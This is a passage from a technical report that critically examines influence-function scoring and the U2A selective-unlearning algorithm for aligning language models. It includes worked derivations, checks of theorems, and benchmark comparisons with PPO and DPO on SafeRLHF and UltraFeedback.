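| A | (−1, 1) | −3 | +1.5 |
| B | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
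| C | (2, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |

Unlearning A moves the parameters by −½ · (−1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), which raises J by 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Unlearning B makes a bad answer rarer but doesn't change J, and unlearning C lowers J by 0.5. If the developer unlearns all three with a weight of 1/3 each, the estimated change in J is (1.5 + 0 − 0.5)/3, or about +0.33. Putting the same total weight on A alone gives +1.5.

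It may seem odd that unlearning a bad answer such as C could lower the average reward. The reason becomes clearer if ∇J is written out with a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

∇J = average over the model's own responses y′ of (r(y′) − r̄) ∇log π_θ(y′)

Here r̄ is the average reward. Substituting this into the formula shows that the score depends on the inner products between ∇log π_θ(y) and ∇log π_θ(y′). The product is positive when a step that makes the bad answer y less likely also makes the response y′ less likely. Unlearning y therefore raises J if the responses that become less likely along with it mostly have below-average reward. For example, y might be a courteous, well-organized guide to breaking into a house. Unlearning it could also make the model less courteous and less organized when explaining how to change a lock. A negative example unlike anything the model writes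 will have a score near zero, however bad it is.

### Whether unlearning bad answers always helps

Feng and colleagues tested this with LLaMA2 on SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HaluEval. They drew 150 random groups of 32 negative examples, unlearned each group at weight 1 and compared the resulting changes in alignment. Unlearning some groups improved alignment while unlearning others made it worse, and the size of the change varied widely.

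If the effects of single examples roughly add up, they probably vary even more than the effects of these groups, because averaging 32 independent effects reduces their spread by a factor of about 5.7 (the square root of 32). But random variation between runs would also produce a mix of gains and losses, and Feng and colleagues give no margin of error for the changes.

They do offer an explanation that would not hold if the results were pure noise. They scored each token with the reward model Beaver-7B-v3.0 and counted it as low-reward if it scored below the dataset's average (−1.74 for SafeRLHF, 0.90 for UltraFeedback and −0.78 for HaluEval). On SafeRLHF, unlearning mostly helped when more than 60% of a group's tokens were low-reward and mostly hurt when fewer were. This fits the reasoning behind ATWU, since unlearning a whole response also suppresses any good text in it.

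The evidence is suggestive at best. Feng and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 60% threshold, and picking a threshold to fit the results would make them look stronger than they are. They also seem to have used Beaver both to score tokens and to measure alignment, so part of the pattern could come from quirks of that one reward model.

Similar results from pretraining make the explanation more plausible. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output from Pythia-160M, a small language model, to its training documents. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The scores for whole documents had combined the influence of toxic passages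 with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalized about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, and the model's text stayed about as fluent.

### Influence scores for preference pairs

The same derivation works for the data that train a reward model. The developer replaces ℓ_i with the reward model's loss on one preference pair, and J with the loss on a validation set of trusted pairs. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, define the score as

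−∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

The score for pair i is the rate at which the validation loss L_val changes as the pair's weight increases, so a high positive score means that the pair harms the reward model.

They tested whether the scores could find biased labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset and switched some labels to imitate careless annotators. In one version they switched 6.56% of the labels (about 980 pairs) to favour the longer response. In the other they switched 4.17% (about 630 pairs) to favour the more sycophantic response, meaning the one that flatters the user or agrees too readily. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and scored every pair. The validation set for length bias contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response had won, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response had won.

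The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen switched pair scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy, while methods based on the reward model's confidence or on distance from the validation examples reached about 0.6. At the same false positive rate, influence scores also detected 5.3% more of the switched pairs than GPT-4o for length bias and 14.8% more for sycophancy.

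Artificial errors may be easier to find than real ones, so Min and colleagues also had people check pairs from the original dataset. Of the 100 pairs with the highest scores for length bias, 47 were mislabelled, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. Among 100 random pairs, 13 were mislabelled. The scores help annotators decide which pairs to check first. They are less suitable for automatic correction, because switching the labels of all 100 high-scoring pairs would have corrected 47 labels but made 38 correct ones wrong.

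Finding bad labels also does not guarantee a better reward model. Min and colleagues report higher accuracy after switching the labels of high-scoring pairs and retraining, but they measured it on the same kind of validation set they had used to compute the scores. They also simulated an expert who labelled 432 pairs and a non-expert who labelled 8,218. The non-expert used influence scores to adjust how he weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity. His agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%.

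Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, found a similarly small gain when they deleted pairs. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from the TL;DR dataset and a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B. To save computing time, they gave the model only the summaries, not the texts being summarized. They scored every training pair against 100 validation pairs, removed the worst and retrained from the original checkpoint.

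Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, with accuracy 1.5% higher than with the full dataset, but the gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy between 50% and 70% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could not have reliably detected a gain of this size. The experiment is better evidence that a developer can discard some pairs without losing much, since accuracy was about the same with 15% less data.

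Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tried gradient similarity, which replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. U2A's score has the same form, with J in place of the validation loss. Gradient similarity was no better than random deletion at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than the full influence score at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% ranked most helpful by influence left it at roughly 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that harmful examples lie where the loss curves sharply, so a method that ignores curvature misses them. But they report that both methods largely agreed on which examples were worst. If that is right, deleting those examples should have had similar results, and the difference between the methods may be mostly noise.

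Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that U2A's score fails at its own task, because the two methods predict different things. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias predicted the result of retraining, where the remaining data limit how much the model changes, while U2A predicts the result of unlearning under a penalty. As Matlin and colleagues argue, an estimate of what one change to the data will do doesn't justify a different change. A developer would therefore be wrong to use U2A's score to decide which pairs to filter before retraining.

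### When the step is not small

Every influence score is a linear forecast from the trained model, and it becomes less accurate as the model moves further from that point. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ gives a bad answer with probability σ(θ), and that it starts at θ = 0, where the probability is 50%, with λ = 1. At ω = 1, the forecast is θ = −0.25, close to the true minimum of about −0.285. At ω = 10, the forecast is −2.5, but the true minimum is about −4.97. The corresponding probabilities of a bad answer are 7.6% and 0.7%.

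The forecast falls short because gradient ascent makes larger updates as an answer becomes less likely. NPO makes smaller ones, but its weight W equals 1 at the start, so the influence score is the same for both methods and doesn't capture this difference. U2A's weights sum to one, which keeps each example's weight small, but the overall change can still be large, as the sharp fall in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate showed.

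Feng and colleagues assume that the log-likelihood curves upwards or not at all as the parameters change. In the one-parameter model it curves downwards, with a second derivative of −p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the bad answer. Their formula still holds, because the curvature term is multiplied by the weight ω and vanishes at ω = 0. For larger weights, the curvature matters.

In their later theory, Feng and colleagues assume that the curvature is approximately zero. They cite findings that most eigenvalues of a neural network's Hessian are close to zero, and they note that networks built with ReLU, a simple activation function, are piecewise linear. Neither argument establishes that the curvature is negligible. A few large eigenvalues can have a large effect if the gradients point in their directions. The Llama and Qwen models they used have a smooth activation function instead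 of ReLU, and even in a ReLU network, converting token scores into probabilities adds curvature.

Calculating leave-one-out scores requires inverting the Hessian, which is far too big to invert for a large model. Min and colleagues train only a small set of added parameters, but there are still 42 million of them. They therefore use DataInf, an approximation that inverts a simple matrix for each training example and averages the results, so the calculation needs only inner products between gradients. The upper limit on its error grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer. Actual errors may be much smaller, but nobody can check them against the exact score at this scale.

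The derivation also requires that the loss has a unique minimum nearby and that training has reached it. *Under the Influence* notes that the loss of a neural network is often flat or curved downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train to convergence. An earlier evaluation, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that influence functions performed poorly on most of its tasks and named uncertain convergence during fine-tuning as one cause.

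In practice, the leave-one-out score may estimate something other than the result of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, cites earlier work showing that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response. This is roughly the model a developer would get by starting from the finished model and reducing the example's influence while penalizing changes to the model's outputs and parameters. That procedure is closer to unlearning than to retraining, which suggests that influence scores may work better for choosing a forget set than for choosing which pairs to filter. The study did, however, check its scores against retraining, using 270 small models trained with different groups of data removed.

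### Whose J the score improves

An example's influence score depends on the measure it is computed for. When Min and colleagues replaced their validation pairs from HH with pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for detecting biased labels fell to 0.620. A validation set of only 50 well-matched pairs worked better. Their best results came from validation sets built to expose a particular bias, so the developer had to suspect the bias before looking for it.

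In alignment by unlearning, the measure is J, and its gradient comes from a reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, ∇J points partly towards longer answers. A short, harmless response could then get a high unlearning score because making it rarer makes the other responses longer. Even a perfectly accurate influence calculation can pick the wrong examples this way. Feng and colleagues evaluated their finished models with a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the one in the group experiment. This is a useful safeguard, though two reward models can share a bias if they were trained on similar preference data.

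### Scores that don't add up

Developers unlearn hundreds or thousands of examples at once, and the standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. That is what gave +0.33 for A, B and C. The sum is correct only while the straight-line forecast holds. Suppose now that J curves downwards in the two-parameter model, with a Hessian of −2I. A shift δ in the parameters then changes J by

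∇J · δ − ‖δ‖²

Unlearning A shifts the parameters by (0.5, −0.5) and raises J by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If the developer also unlearns an exact copy of A, the shift doubles to (1, −1) but the total gain is still 3 − 2 = 1, so the copy adds nothing even though its own score is as high as A's.

Redundant examples can also make the sum too small. If a dataset contains two nearly identical pairs, removing one changes the model little because it still learns the same thing from the other, but removing both may change it considerably. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that influence scores tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group and overestimate the effect of adding one.

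Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the sum by including the curvature of the target measure. Applied to unlearning, their approach adds a term for each pair of examples i and j:

(ω_i ω_j / 4λ²) ∇log π_iᵀ H_J ∇log π_j

H_J is the Hessian of J, and the two gradients are of the examples' log-likelihoods. The term is −1 for A and its copy, which explains the missing gain. It is zero or positive for examples that move the model in unrelated or opposite directions, at least if J curves downwards everywhere.

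Heo and colleagues tested their original version by retraining small models without various groups of similar examples and comparing the true effects with the estimates. They used six combinations of dataset and model, mostly with image classifiers. In all six, their method ranked the groups more accurately than summed scores did, raising the rank correlation with the true effects by as much as 0.67. In some of the harder cases, the summed scores were almost uncorrelated with the true effects.

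They then chose training data for Llama-3.1-8B from a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples (5% of the pool), fine-tuned the model on them and measured its performance. One of the tasks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| How the examples were chosen | Average over seven tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.00 | 46.75 |
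| Highest individual influence scores | 57.31 | 19.35 |
| Influence scores with the interaction term | 66.85 | 52.69 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores was worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks. In related tests on small image classifiers, Heo and colleagues found that this method picked examples from only a few classes, because the most influential examples tend to resemble one another. A forget set chosen this way could be mostly variations on a single bad answer.

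These experiments concern adding useful data, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to unlearning. The correction is also incomplete because it still adds up individual examples' parameter shifts. Under gradient ascent those shifts can reinforce one another, as they did in the one-parameter model, where a tenfold weight moved θ about 17 times as far. U2A's selection algorithm instead addresses part of the problem by recalculating the scores after each round of unlearning, so an example can drop out of the selection once the model has unlearned similar ones.

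## Choosing and weighting the examples to unlearn: the U2A algorithm

U2A gives each negative example a weight and searches for the weights that most increase the alignment score J after the model unlearns the examples. The first version appeared in April 2025, in *Bridging the Gap Between Preference Alignment and Machine Unlearning* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025). For the ICML 2026 version, Feng and colleagues changed how the algorithm starts, how many examples it adds at a time and the statement of the main theorem. The worked examples and checks of the theory below are this report's own derivations from their formulas.

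### Two nested problems

The problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimization problem sits inside another. Number the negative examples from 1 to n, write ℓ_i(θ) for the log-likelihood of example i, and let ω_i be its weight. The inner problem finds the model that results from unlearning with these weights:

θ(ω) = the θ that minimizes Σ_i ω_i ℓ_i(θ) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

Here θ* are the finished model's parameters, and λ is again the price of moving away from them. The outer problem chooses the weights:

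minimize −J(θ(ω)) + β Σ_i √ω_i, with every ω_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i ω_i = 1

Mathematicians call this set of allowed weights a simplex. An example with zero weight stays out of the forget set. Because the weights must sum to one, the developer can give one example more weight only by taking weight from others.

The language model trains only on negative examples, but J comes from a reward model, so the choice of those examples depends indirectly on good answers.

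The term with β is meant to keep the forget set small. Feng and colleagues chose to penalize the sum of the square roots of the weights. Counting the non-zero weights would be the most direct approach, but the count jumps whenever a weight reaches zero, which makes it hard to optimize. Penalizing the sum of the weights would have no effect, since the sum is always 1. A similar problem comes up in *Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming* (2020), which looks for a small weighted subset to stand in for a whole dataset. There, limiting the sum doesn't limit the number of examples, because scaling all the weights down leaves the inner solution unchanged.

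Even a greedy search, which adds one example at a time, would have to solve the bilevel problem again for every candidate at every step. *Data Summarization via Bilevel Optimization* (2021) calls this impractical for large models and uses a version of generalized matching pursuit, a method that Feng and colleagues adapted. It approximates the outer objective with a linear function at the current weights and adds the example whose weight, when increased, lowers that function fastest. The developer can score all the candidates from a single solution of the inner problem.

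The score is the marginal gain, the rate at which the outer objective falls as example k receives more weight:

gain(k) = −∇Jᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k − β/(2√ω_k)

F is the Hessian of the inner objective. The term containing F repeats the influence calculation at the current weights instead of at zero. The term containing β is the slope of the penalty. The 2025 version gave this formula with both signs reversed but still selected the example with the largest value. Taken literally, that rule favours the examples whose unlearning lowers J most. The published formula has the correct signs.

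### The algorithm step by step

The published algorithm works as follows:

1. Score all the candidates, put the M with the highest gains into the forget set, and give each of them a weight of 1/M.
2. Solve the inner problem by gradient descent with the current weights. This produces an unlearned model.
3. Recalculate the gains of the remaining candidates with that model, and add the N highest to the forget set.
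4. Hold the model fixed and adjust the weights of all the examples in the set.
5. Compare the outer objective with its previous value. If it has fallen by no more than δ, stop and return the previous set with its previous weights. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Feng and colleagues set λ = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and allowed at most 10 rounds. On SafeRLHF, M was 1,536 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On UltraFeedback, it was 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They don't report N, which is needed to repeat the experiment. By comparison, the 2025 algorithm started from one random example and added one more in each round.

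Starting with a large batch saves many rounds, but it weakens the protection against redundant examples, because recalculating the gains only helps with examples that U2A adds later. If the dataset contains 50 copies of the same high-scoring insult, U2A can select all 50 in step 1. The weight update then treats them identically because their gradients are identical.

The stopping rule can also end the search at the first comparison if the improvement is too small. U2A then returns the original M examples with equal weights, having ranked the candidates only once and taken the top M.

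### How the weights change

Ordinary gradient descent could make some weights negative or change their sum. U2A avoids this with mirror descent, which looks for new weights that lower the outer objective g but stay close to the old ones, as measured by the KL divergence:

minimize Σ_i ω_i ∇_i g + (1/η) D_KL(ω ‖ ω_old), over the simplex

The step size η sets how far the weights may move. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight must equal the same constant, because the developer can only trade weight between examples:

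∇_i g + (1/η)[log(ω_i/ω_i,old) + 1] = constant

Solving for ω_i gives the closed form that Feng and colleagues use:

ω_i = ω_i,old · exp(−η ∇_i g) / Σ_j ω_j,old · exp(−η ∇_j g)

Since ∇_i g is the negative gain, the rule multiplies each weight by exp(η · gain) and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

An example that enters the set in step 3 needs a positive starting weight, because the updates are multiplicative and would leave a weight of zero unchanged. The published algorithm doesn't specify this starting weight. The 2025 version gave each new example a weight of 1, so the developer has to rescale the weights to make them sum to one, as required.

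It is also unclear whether the experiments used this formula. Feng and colleagues write in their appendix that they updated the weights with AdamW, a standard optimizer for neural networks, at a learning rate of 0.03. AdamW's first step typically changes each variable by about the learning rate, which is roughly 30 times a starting weight of 1/1,024. They may have applied AdamW to the logarithms of the weights, where a change of 0.03 is small. That would resemble mirror descent but give different results.

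### Replacing the curvature with a constant

Like the Hessian in the leave-one-out score, F is far too big to invert directly. In 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed the conjugate gradient method, which finds the product of F⁻¹ and a vector through repeated calculations without ever writing F down. The published implementation takes a much bigger shortcut and replaces the Hessian of each ℓ_i with the identity matrix I. As the weights sum to one and λ = 1,

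F = Σ_i ω_i I + 2λI = 3I

and the gain becomes

gain(k) = −⅓ ∇J · ∇ℓ_k − β/(2√ω_k)

For candidates with equal weights, the ranking now depends only on the inner product of two gradients. The influence score for unlearning has ½ instead of ⅓, so it would rank the candidates in the same order. For the first M examples, the bilevel formulation therefore adds nothing to a simple ranking by influence score. It can make a difference only later, when U2A calculates the gradients for a partly unlearned model and adjusts the weights.

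The shortcut doesn't match the theory, which assumes that the Hessian of the log-likelihoods is approximately zero and would give F = 2I. Multiplying by ⅓ instead of ½ doesn't affect the ranking of examples, but it does affect their weights, because it makes every effect on J a third smaller relative to the penalty.

With F = 3I, the forecast shift in the parameters is minus one third of the weighted average of the examples' gradients. An average can't be longer than the longest gradient in it, so the forecast implies that unlearning 1,024 examples together moves the model no further than unlearning only the example with the longest gradient, at weight 1. But single examples hardly moved the parameters in practice, so the successful runs probably took the model well beyond the range in which the forecast is reliable.

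### One weight update by hand

In the two-parameter model, the log-likelihood gradients of negative examples A, B and C have inner products of −3, 0 and 1 with ∇J. Under the shortcut, a unit of weight changes J by an estimated +1 if placed on A, 0 if placed on B and −⅓ if placed on C.

Each example starts with a weight of ⅓. With β = 0.5, the penalty's slope is 0.25/√(1/3) = 0.433 for all three. The gains are therefore 1 − 0.433 = 0.567 for A, −0.433 for B and −0.766 for C. With η = 1, the update multiplies the weights by exp(0.567) = 1.763, exp(−0.433) = 0.649 and exp(−0.766) = 0.465. Dividing by the sum gives new weights of 0.613, 0.225 and 0.162.

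The table continues for one more update and compares the results with putting all the weight on A. It gives the outer objective relative to the untouched model's −J, and lower values are better.

| Stage | A | B | C | Estimated change in J | Outer objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | +0.22 | 0.64 |
| After one update | 0.613 | 0.225 | 0.162 | +0.56 | 0.27 |
| After two updates | 0.861 | 0.095 | 0.044 | +0.85 | −0.12 |
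| All weight on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.50 |

The penalty has no effect in the first update, because it multiplies all three weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division. In the second update, it makes the weight concentrate on A faster. Its slope is now 0.32 for A but 0.62 for C, so it reduces C's weight, the smallest, proportionally the most. After two updates, A's weight is 0.86, compared with 0.83 without the penalty.

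### A penalty that favours a single example

The square-root penalty is concave, although Feng and colleagues describe it as strictly convex. A convex function's value at an average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. With four examples, putting all the weight on any one of them gives Σ√ω_i = 1. Averaging these four choices gives each example a weight of ¼, and the sum becomes 4 × ½ = 2, whereas a strictly convex penalty would be less than 1 there.

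The concavity is partly deliberate, because a penalty that keeps the forget set small has to be larger when the weight is more spread out. However, it means the convergence theory for convex problems no longer applies. In step 4 the model is fixed, so the estimated change in J is linear in the weights. Adding the concave penalty makes the objective concave, and a concave function on a simplex always reaches its minimum at a corner, where one example has all the weight. If the developer ran the weight update to completion from equal weights, U2A would give practically all the weight to the example with the highest gain.

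That single example might still not be the best answer to the full bilevel problem, because if J curves downwards, a mixture of different examples can raise it more than any one of them. The mixture is better only if this extra gain is larger than the extra penalty. Spreading the weight equally over m examples, instead of putting it all on one, increases the penalty by β(√m − 1). With β = 0.5, that is 0.21 for two examples and 15.5 for 1,024.

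U2A with gradient ascent raised the reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SafeRLHF by about 12 points. If the selection used the same reward scale and the final set held 1,024 examples with roughly equal weights, this result would score worse on the stated objective than unlearning a single example that has no effect on J. Any large and successful forget set would therefore be large because the procedure starts with M examples and stops before the weights concentrate, not because a large set is optimal for the stated problem.

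The penalty may still be useful in the stopping rule. Enlarging the set from 1,024 to 1,124 equally weighted examples adds about 0.76 to the outer objective, so the search continues only if J rises by more than that. Each batch must therefore raise J by a minimum amount, which β sets.

### Scoring an example that has no weight

A candidate outside the forget set has ω_k = 0. The penalty's slope, β/(2√ω_k), is infinite at zero, so every such candidate has a gain of minus infinity. The formula as printed therefore can't select the first M examples or any later batch.

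The natural fix is to drop the penalty term when comparing candidates. This is valid if every new example will get the same small weight w, because each then adds the same β√w to the penalty and the candidates' ranking doesn't change. With the identity shortcut as well, only the gradient inner product is left to rank them.

Even without that term, adding an example may not be worthwhile. Suppose a unit of weight on a new example raises J by a, and ignore the weight it takes from the others. A weight of w then improves the outer objective only if aw > β√w, which requires w > (β/a)². With a = 1 and β = 0.5, the example needs a weight above 0.25 to improve the objective. At most three examples in a set of a thousand can have that much weight.

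The infinite slope also undermines the convergence result in the 2025 version, which states that the gap between the algorithm's solution and the optimum after t rounds is at most (8L + 4ε₁)/(t + 3). Here ε₁ is the initial gap and L limits how quickly the slope of the outer objective can change. No finite L exists for a square root near zero, so the bound doesn't apply to this objective. Some other bilevel unlearning work does have convergence guarantees. Asif and Amiri (2026) report them for both convex and non-convex cases in *Ofmu*, where the outer problem restores the model's usefulness.

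### Whether the inner problem has one solution

U2A's formulas treat θ(ω) as a single, well-defined model. To justify this, Feng and colleagues assume that the log-likelihood is convex (Assumption 4.1). This assumption is false in the one-parameter example, where the log-likelihood on its own has no minimum.

The quadratic penalty can repair this. Let a model give the bad answer with probability p = σ(xθ), where x measures how strongly the parameter affects the answer. The second derivative of the inner objective is

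2λ − ω x² p(1 − p)

and p(1 − p) is never more than ¼. With λ = 1, ω = 1 and x = 1, the second derivative is at least 1.75, so the problem is strictly convex and has exactly one solution. In this case the conclusion Feng and colleagues need is true even though their assumption is false.

With x = 3, the second derivative falls to 2 − 9/4 = −0.25 at p = ½, and convexity fails. The gain formula can then give the wrong sign, because it divides by this negative number. The identity shortcut avoids this by always dividing by 3, but it also removes any warning that the problem is no longer convex. For a language model, whether λ = 1 keeps the problem convex depends on curvatures that Feng and colleagues don't measure. They could make the weaker assumption that the weighted log-likelihoods never curve downwards by more than 2λ, which would still give a unique solution.

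### What Theorem 4.4 proves

In the published version, Theorem 4.4 gives a condition under which a developer can improve an existing set of weights. It assumes that the log-likelihoods have almost no curvature, and it leaves out the square-root penalty. If the gradients of J and of the total log-likelihood of the negative examples are linearly independent, ignoring any directions that don't affect the examples' gradients, then some change of weights raises J without raising the average log-likelihood of all the negative examples, which Feng and colleagues use to measure unlearning.

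The core of the argument is sound. The change in J and the change in the average log-likelihood are both straight-line functions of the weights, to a first approximation. When two such functions aren't multiples of each other, some direction raises one and lowers the other. (The proof also gives the inverse of the curvature matrix as λI where it should be I/λ, but this makes no difference at λ = 1.)

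In the last line, Feng and colleagues rescale the new weights to sum to one, which changes the effects they calculated before rescaling. A, B and C illustrate this problem. Their average gradient is (⅔, ⅔), and its inner products with the individual gradients are 0, 1 and 5/3. Dividing these by 3 as before gives the estimated drop in average log-likelihood per unit of weight, which is 0 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.56 for C.

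| Weights on A, B and C | Estimated change in J | Estimated change in average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | +0.22 | −0.30 |
| 0.667, 0.333, 0.333 (A doubled, not rescaled) | +0.56 | −0.30 |
| 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 (A doubled, rescaled) | +0.42 | −0.22 |
| 0.467, 0, 0.533 | +0.29 | −0.30 |

Doubling A's weight satisfies the theorem, since J rises and the average log-likelihood stays the same. After rescaling, B and C have less weight and the unlearning is weaker. A better direction here is to move all of B's weight to A and C, which keeps the unlearning constant but raises J only from +0.22 to +0.29.

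The theorem must therefore be restricted to changes that keep the sum of the weights fixed, and its condition must be stricter. If every example had the same gain, for instance, redistributing the weights would not change J, to a first approximation, yet the proof's condition could still hold.

The theorem also doesn't give a minimum size for the improvement. J might rise by 5 points or by 0.0001. The calculation is valid only for very small changes, so the developer can't assume that a larger step in the same direction will keep helping. The theorem doesn't show that U2A finds the helpful direction, either. U2A's weight update follows the gain, which doesn't account for the average log-likelihood. From equal weights, the update moves towards A alone, which in this example would leave the average log-likelihood where it was before any unlearning.

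Finally, the proof doesn't rule out negative weights. At weights of 0.467, 0 and 0.533, J can rise further only if B's weight becomes negative, provided the weights still sum to one and the unlearning isn't weakened. A negative weight turns unlearning into ordinary training, so the developer would be training the model to give the bad answer in B.

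## How selective unlearning compares with PPO and DPO on benchmarks

Theorem 4.4 doesn't guarantee any particular gain in alignment, so the evidence for U2A has to come from experiments. Feng and colleagues compared it with PPO and DPO on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B. U2A came close to DPO by several measures on Llama 3.1 and Qwen, but on Llama 2 it raised the reward only about a third as much as DPO did.

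### A model trained to misbehave

The "original" model in these experiments is a released model that Feng and colleagues first fine-tune on a mixture of chosen and rejected responses, so that it has something to unlearn. For SafeRLHF, they set aside 2,000 preference pairs for testing and use a fifth of the rest (2,407 pairs) for PPO and DPO. The sizes they report imply that the fine-tuning mixture contains about 9,630 responses. Rejected responses make up 65% of the mixture, and U2A chooses its forget set from 65% of those, or 4,069 examples. For UltraFeedback, the two shares are 70% and 80%.

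After this fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 85% of the harmful test requests, as measured by ASR-Answer. A large improvement from that starting point shows that U2A can undo recent damage when the developer has the examples that caused it. It is weaker evidence that U2A would improve a released model, whose remaining harmful behavior may come from pretraining text that nobody can list.

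Feng and colleagues chose the two shares for SafeRLHF by trying 40 combinations and scoring the resulting models on the alignment test set, apparently the same 2,000 prompts as in the final comparison. For UltraFeedback, they say they chose values that gave a more pronounced improvement. Choosing the shares this way probably favours unlearning, because they determine how much damage there is to undo and how many examples U2A can choose from. PPO and DPO train on a separate part of the data, whose size doesn't depend on the shares.

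The amounts of training data also differ. On SafeRLHF, U2A could choose from 4,069 negative examples, while PPO and DPO had 2,407 pairs. Each pair contains two responses, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

### Results on Llama 3.1

The rewards below come from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Each row with U2A uses the named unlearning method on the examples and weights that U2A selected.

| Training of Llama 3.1 | SafeRLHF: reward | SafeRLHF: harmful answers (ASR-Answer) | UltraFeedback: length-controlled win rate |
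|---|---|---|---|
| Original (fine-tuned on the mixture) | −19.8 | 84.8% | 10.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | −17.9 | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| GA on all the candidates | −18.0 | 82.9% | 13.1% |
| GA with U2A | −7.6 | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| GradDiff with U2A | −12.6 | 10.3% | 24.2% |
| NPO with U2A | −13.8 | 69.8% | 20.6% |
| PPO | −8.6 | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| DPO | −7.2 | 0.0% | 25.3% or 29.3% |

On SafeRLHF, GA with U2A raises average reward by 12.2 points over the original model, nearly as much as DPO's 12.7. But it gives a harmful answer to about one harmful request in six, while DPO gives none. Average reward can hide this difference because good replies to most prompts can make up for terrible replies to a few. GradDiff with U2A gives fewer harmful answers than GA with U2A, even though its average reward is five points lower. For a developer trying to stop harmful answers, the attack success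 rate, which measures how often harmful requests get them, is probably more relevant than average reward, and PPO and DPO do clearly better on it.

Feng and colleagues report DPO's win rate as 25.3% in one table and 29.3% in another, probably because of a typing error. GA with U2A ties with DPO if the lower figure is right and clearly loses if the higher one is, since a win rate of 25% has a standard error of about one percentage point even with 2,000 test prompts. They give the lower figure in their summary for the ICML conference. For GradDiff with U2A on SafeRLHF, they report another version of the attack success rate, ASR-Summary, as 0.173 in that conference summary but 0.078 in the paper.

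NPO gains the least from U2A, although Feng and colleagues trained it with a higher learning rate (1.2 × 10⁻⁴ on SafeRLHF, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ for gradient ascent). This is likely because of its weight W, which Wang and colleagues describe as limiting excessive negative updates. This limit protects the model's other abilities but also slows the suppression that U2A relies on.

### Why U2A does better than retraining

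Privacy researchers treat a model retrained without the removed data as the ideal result of unlearning. In this comparison, gradient ascent (GA) with U2A scores ten reward points higher than the retrained model.

The composition of the training data explains most of this. Removing the 4,069 candidates from the SafeRLHF mixture leaves about 2,190 rejected responses alongside 3,370 chosen ones, so the retrained model still learns to imitate data in which 39% of the responses are bad. It accurately represents a model that never saw the forget set, but such a model is still badly aligned. Gradient ascent can go further than retraining because it keeps lowering the probability of the selected responses, and the effect spreads to similar ones, including some of the 2,190 still in the data.

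Beating this retrained model is therefore a weak result for an alignment method. A harder baseline would be a model fine-tuned on only the 3,370 chosen responses, which are already labeled. Training it would require no reward gradients or search. It might not outperform unlearning, since supervised fine-tuning on good answers did much less than gradient ascent to stop harmful answers in Yao and colleagues' trials. But the comparison would show whether unlearning does any better than leaving out the rejected responses.

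### Selection or a better learning rate

Plain gradient ascent on all the candidates raised Llama 3.1's reward on SafeRLHF by less than two points, whereas gradient ascent on those U2A selected raised it by twelve. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to selection and weighting.

The learning rate could also explain this result. Feng and colleagues took the baselines' settings from the original papers but set U2A's learning rate separately for each model, dataset and unlearning method. Values such as 4.25 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.38 × 10⁻⁵ suggest a fairly fine search. If gradient ascent could wreck OPT-1.3B but hardly changed Llama 3.1, the learning rate for Llama 3.1 may have been too low. This is plausible because Yüce and colleagues found that careful tuning markedly improved several older unlearning methods.

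Feng and colleagues unlearned either the K examples with the highest marginal gain or K random examples, and the high-gain examples gave consistently better results. As K grew and lower-gain examples entered the set, the improvement levelled off or reversed. If both conditions used the same learning rate, this is good evidence that the ranking is informative, but it doesn't show how much of the twelve points comes from the ranking. Measuring that would also require running plain gradient ascent on all the candidates, with a learning rate tuned as carefully as U2A's.

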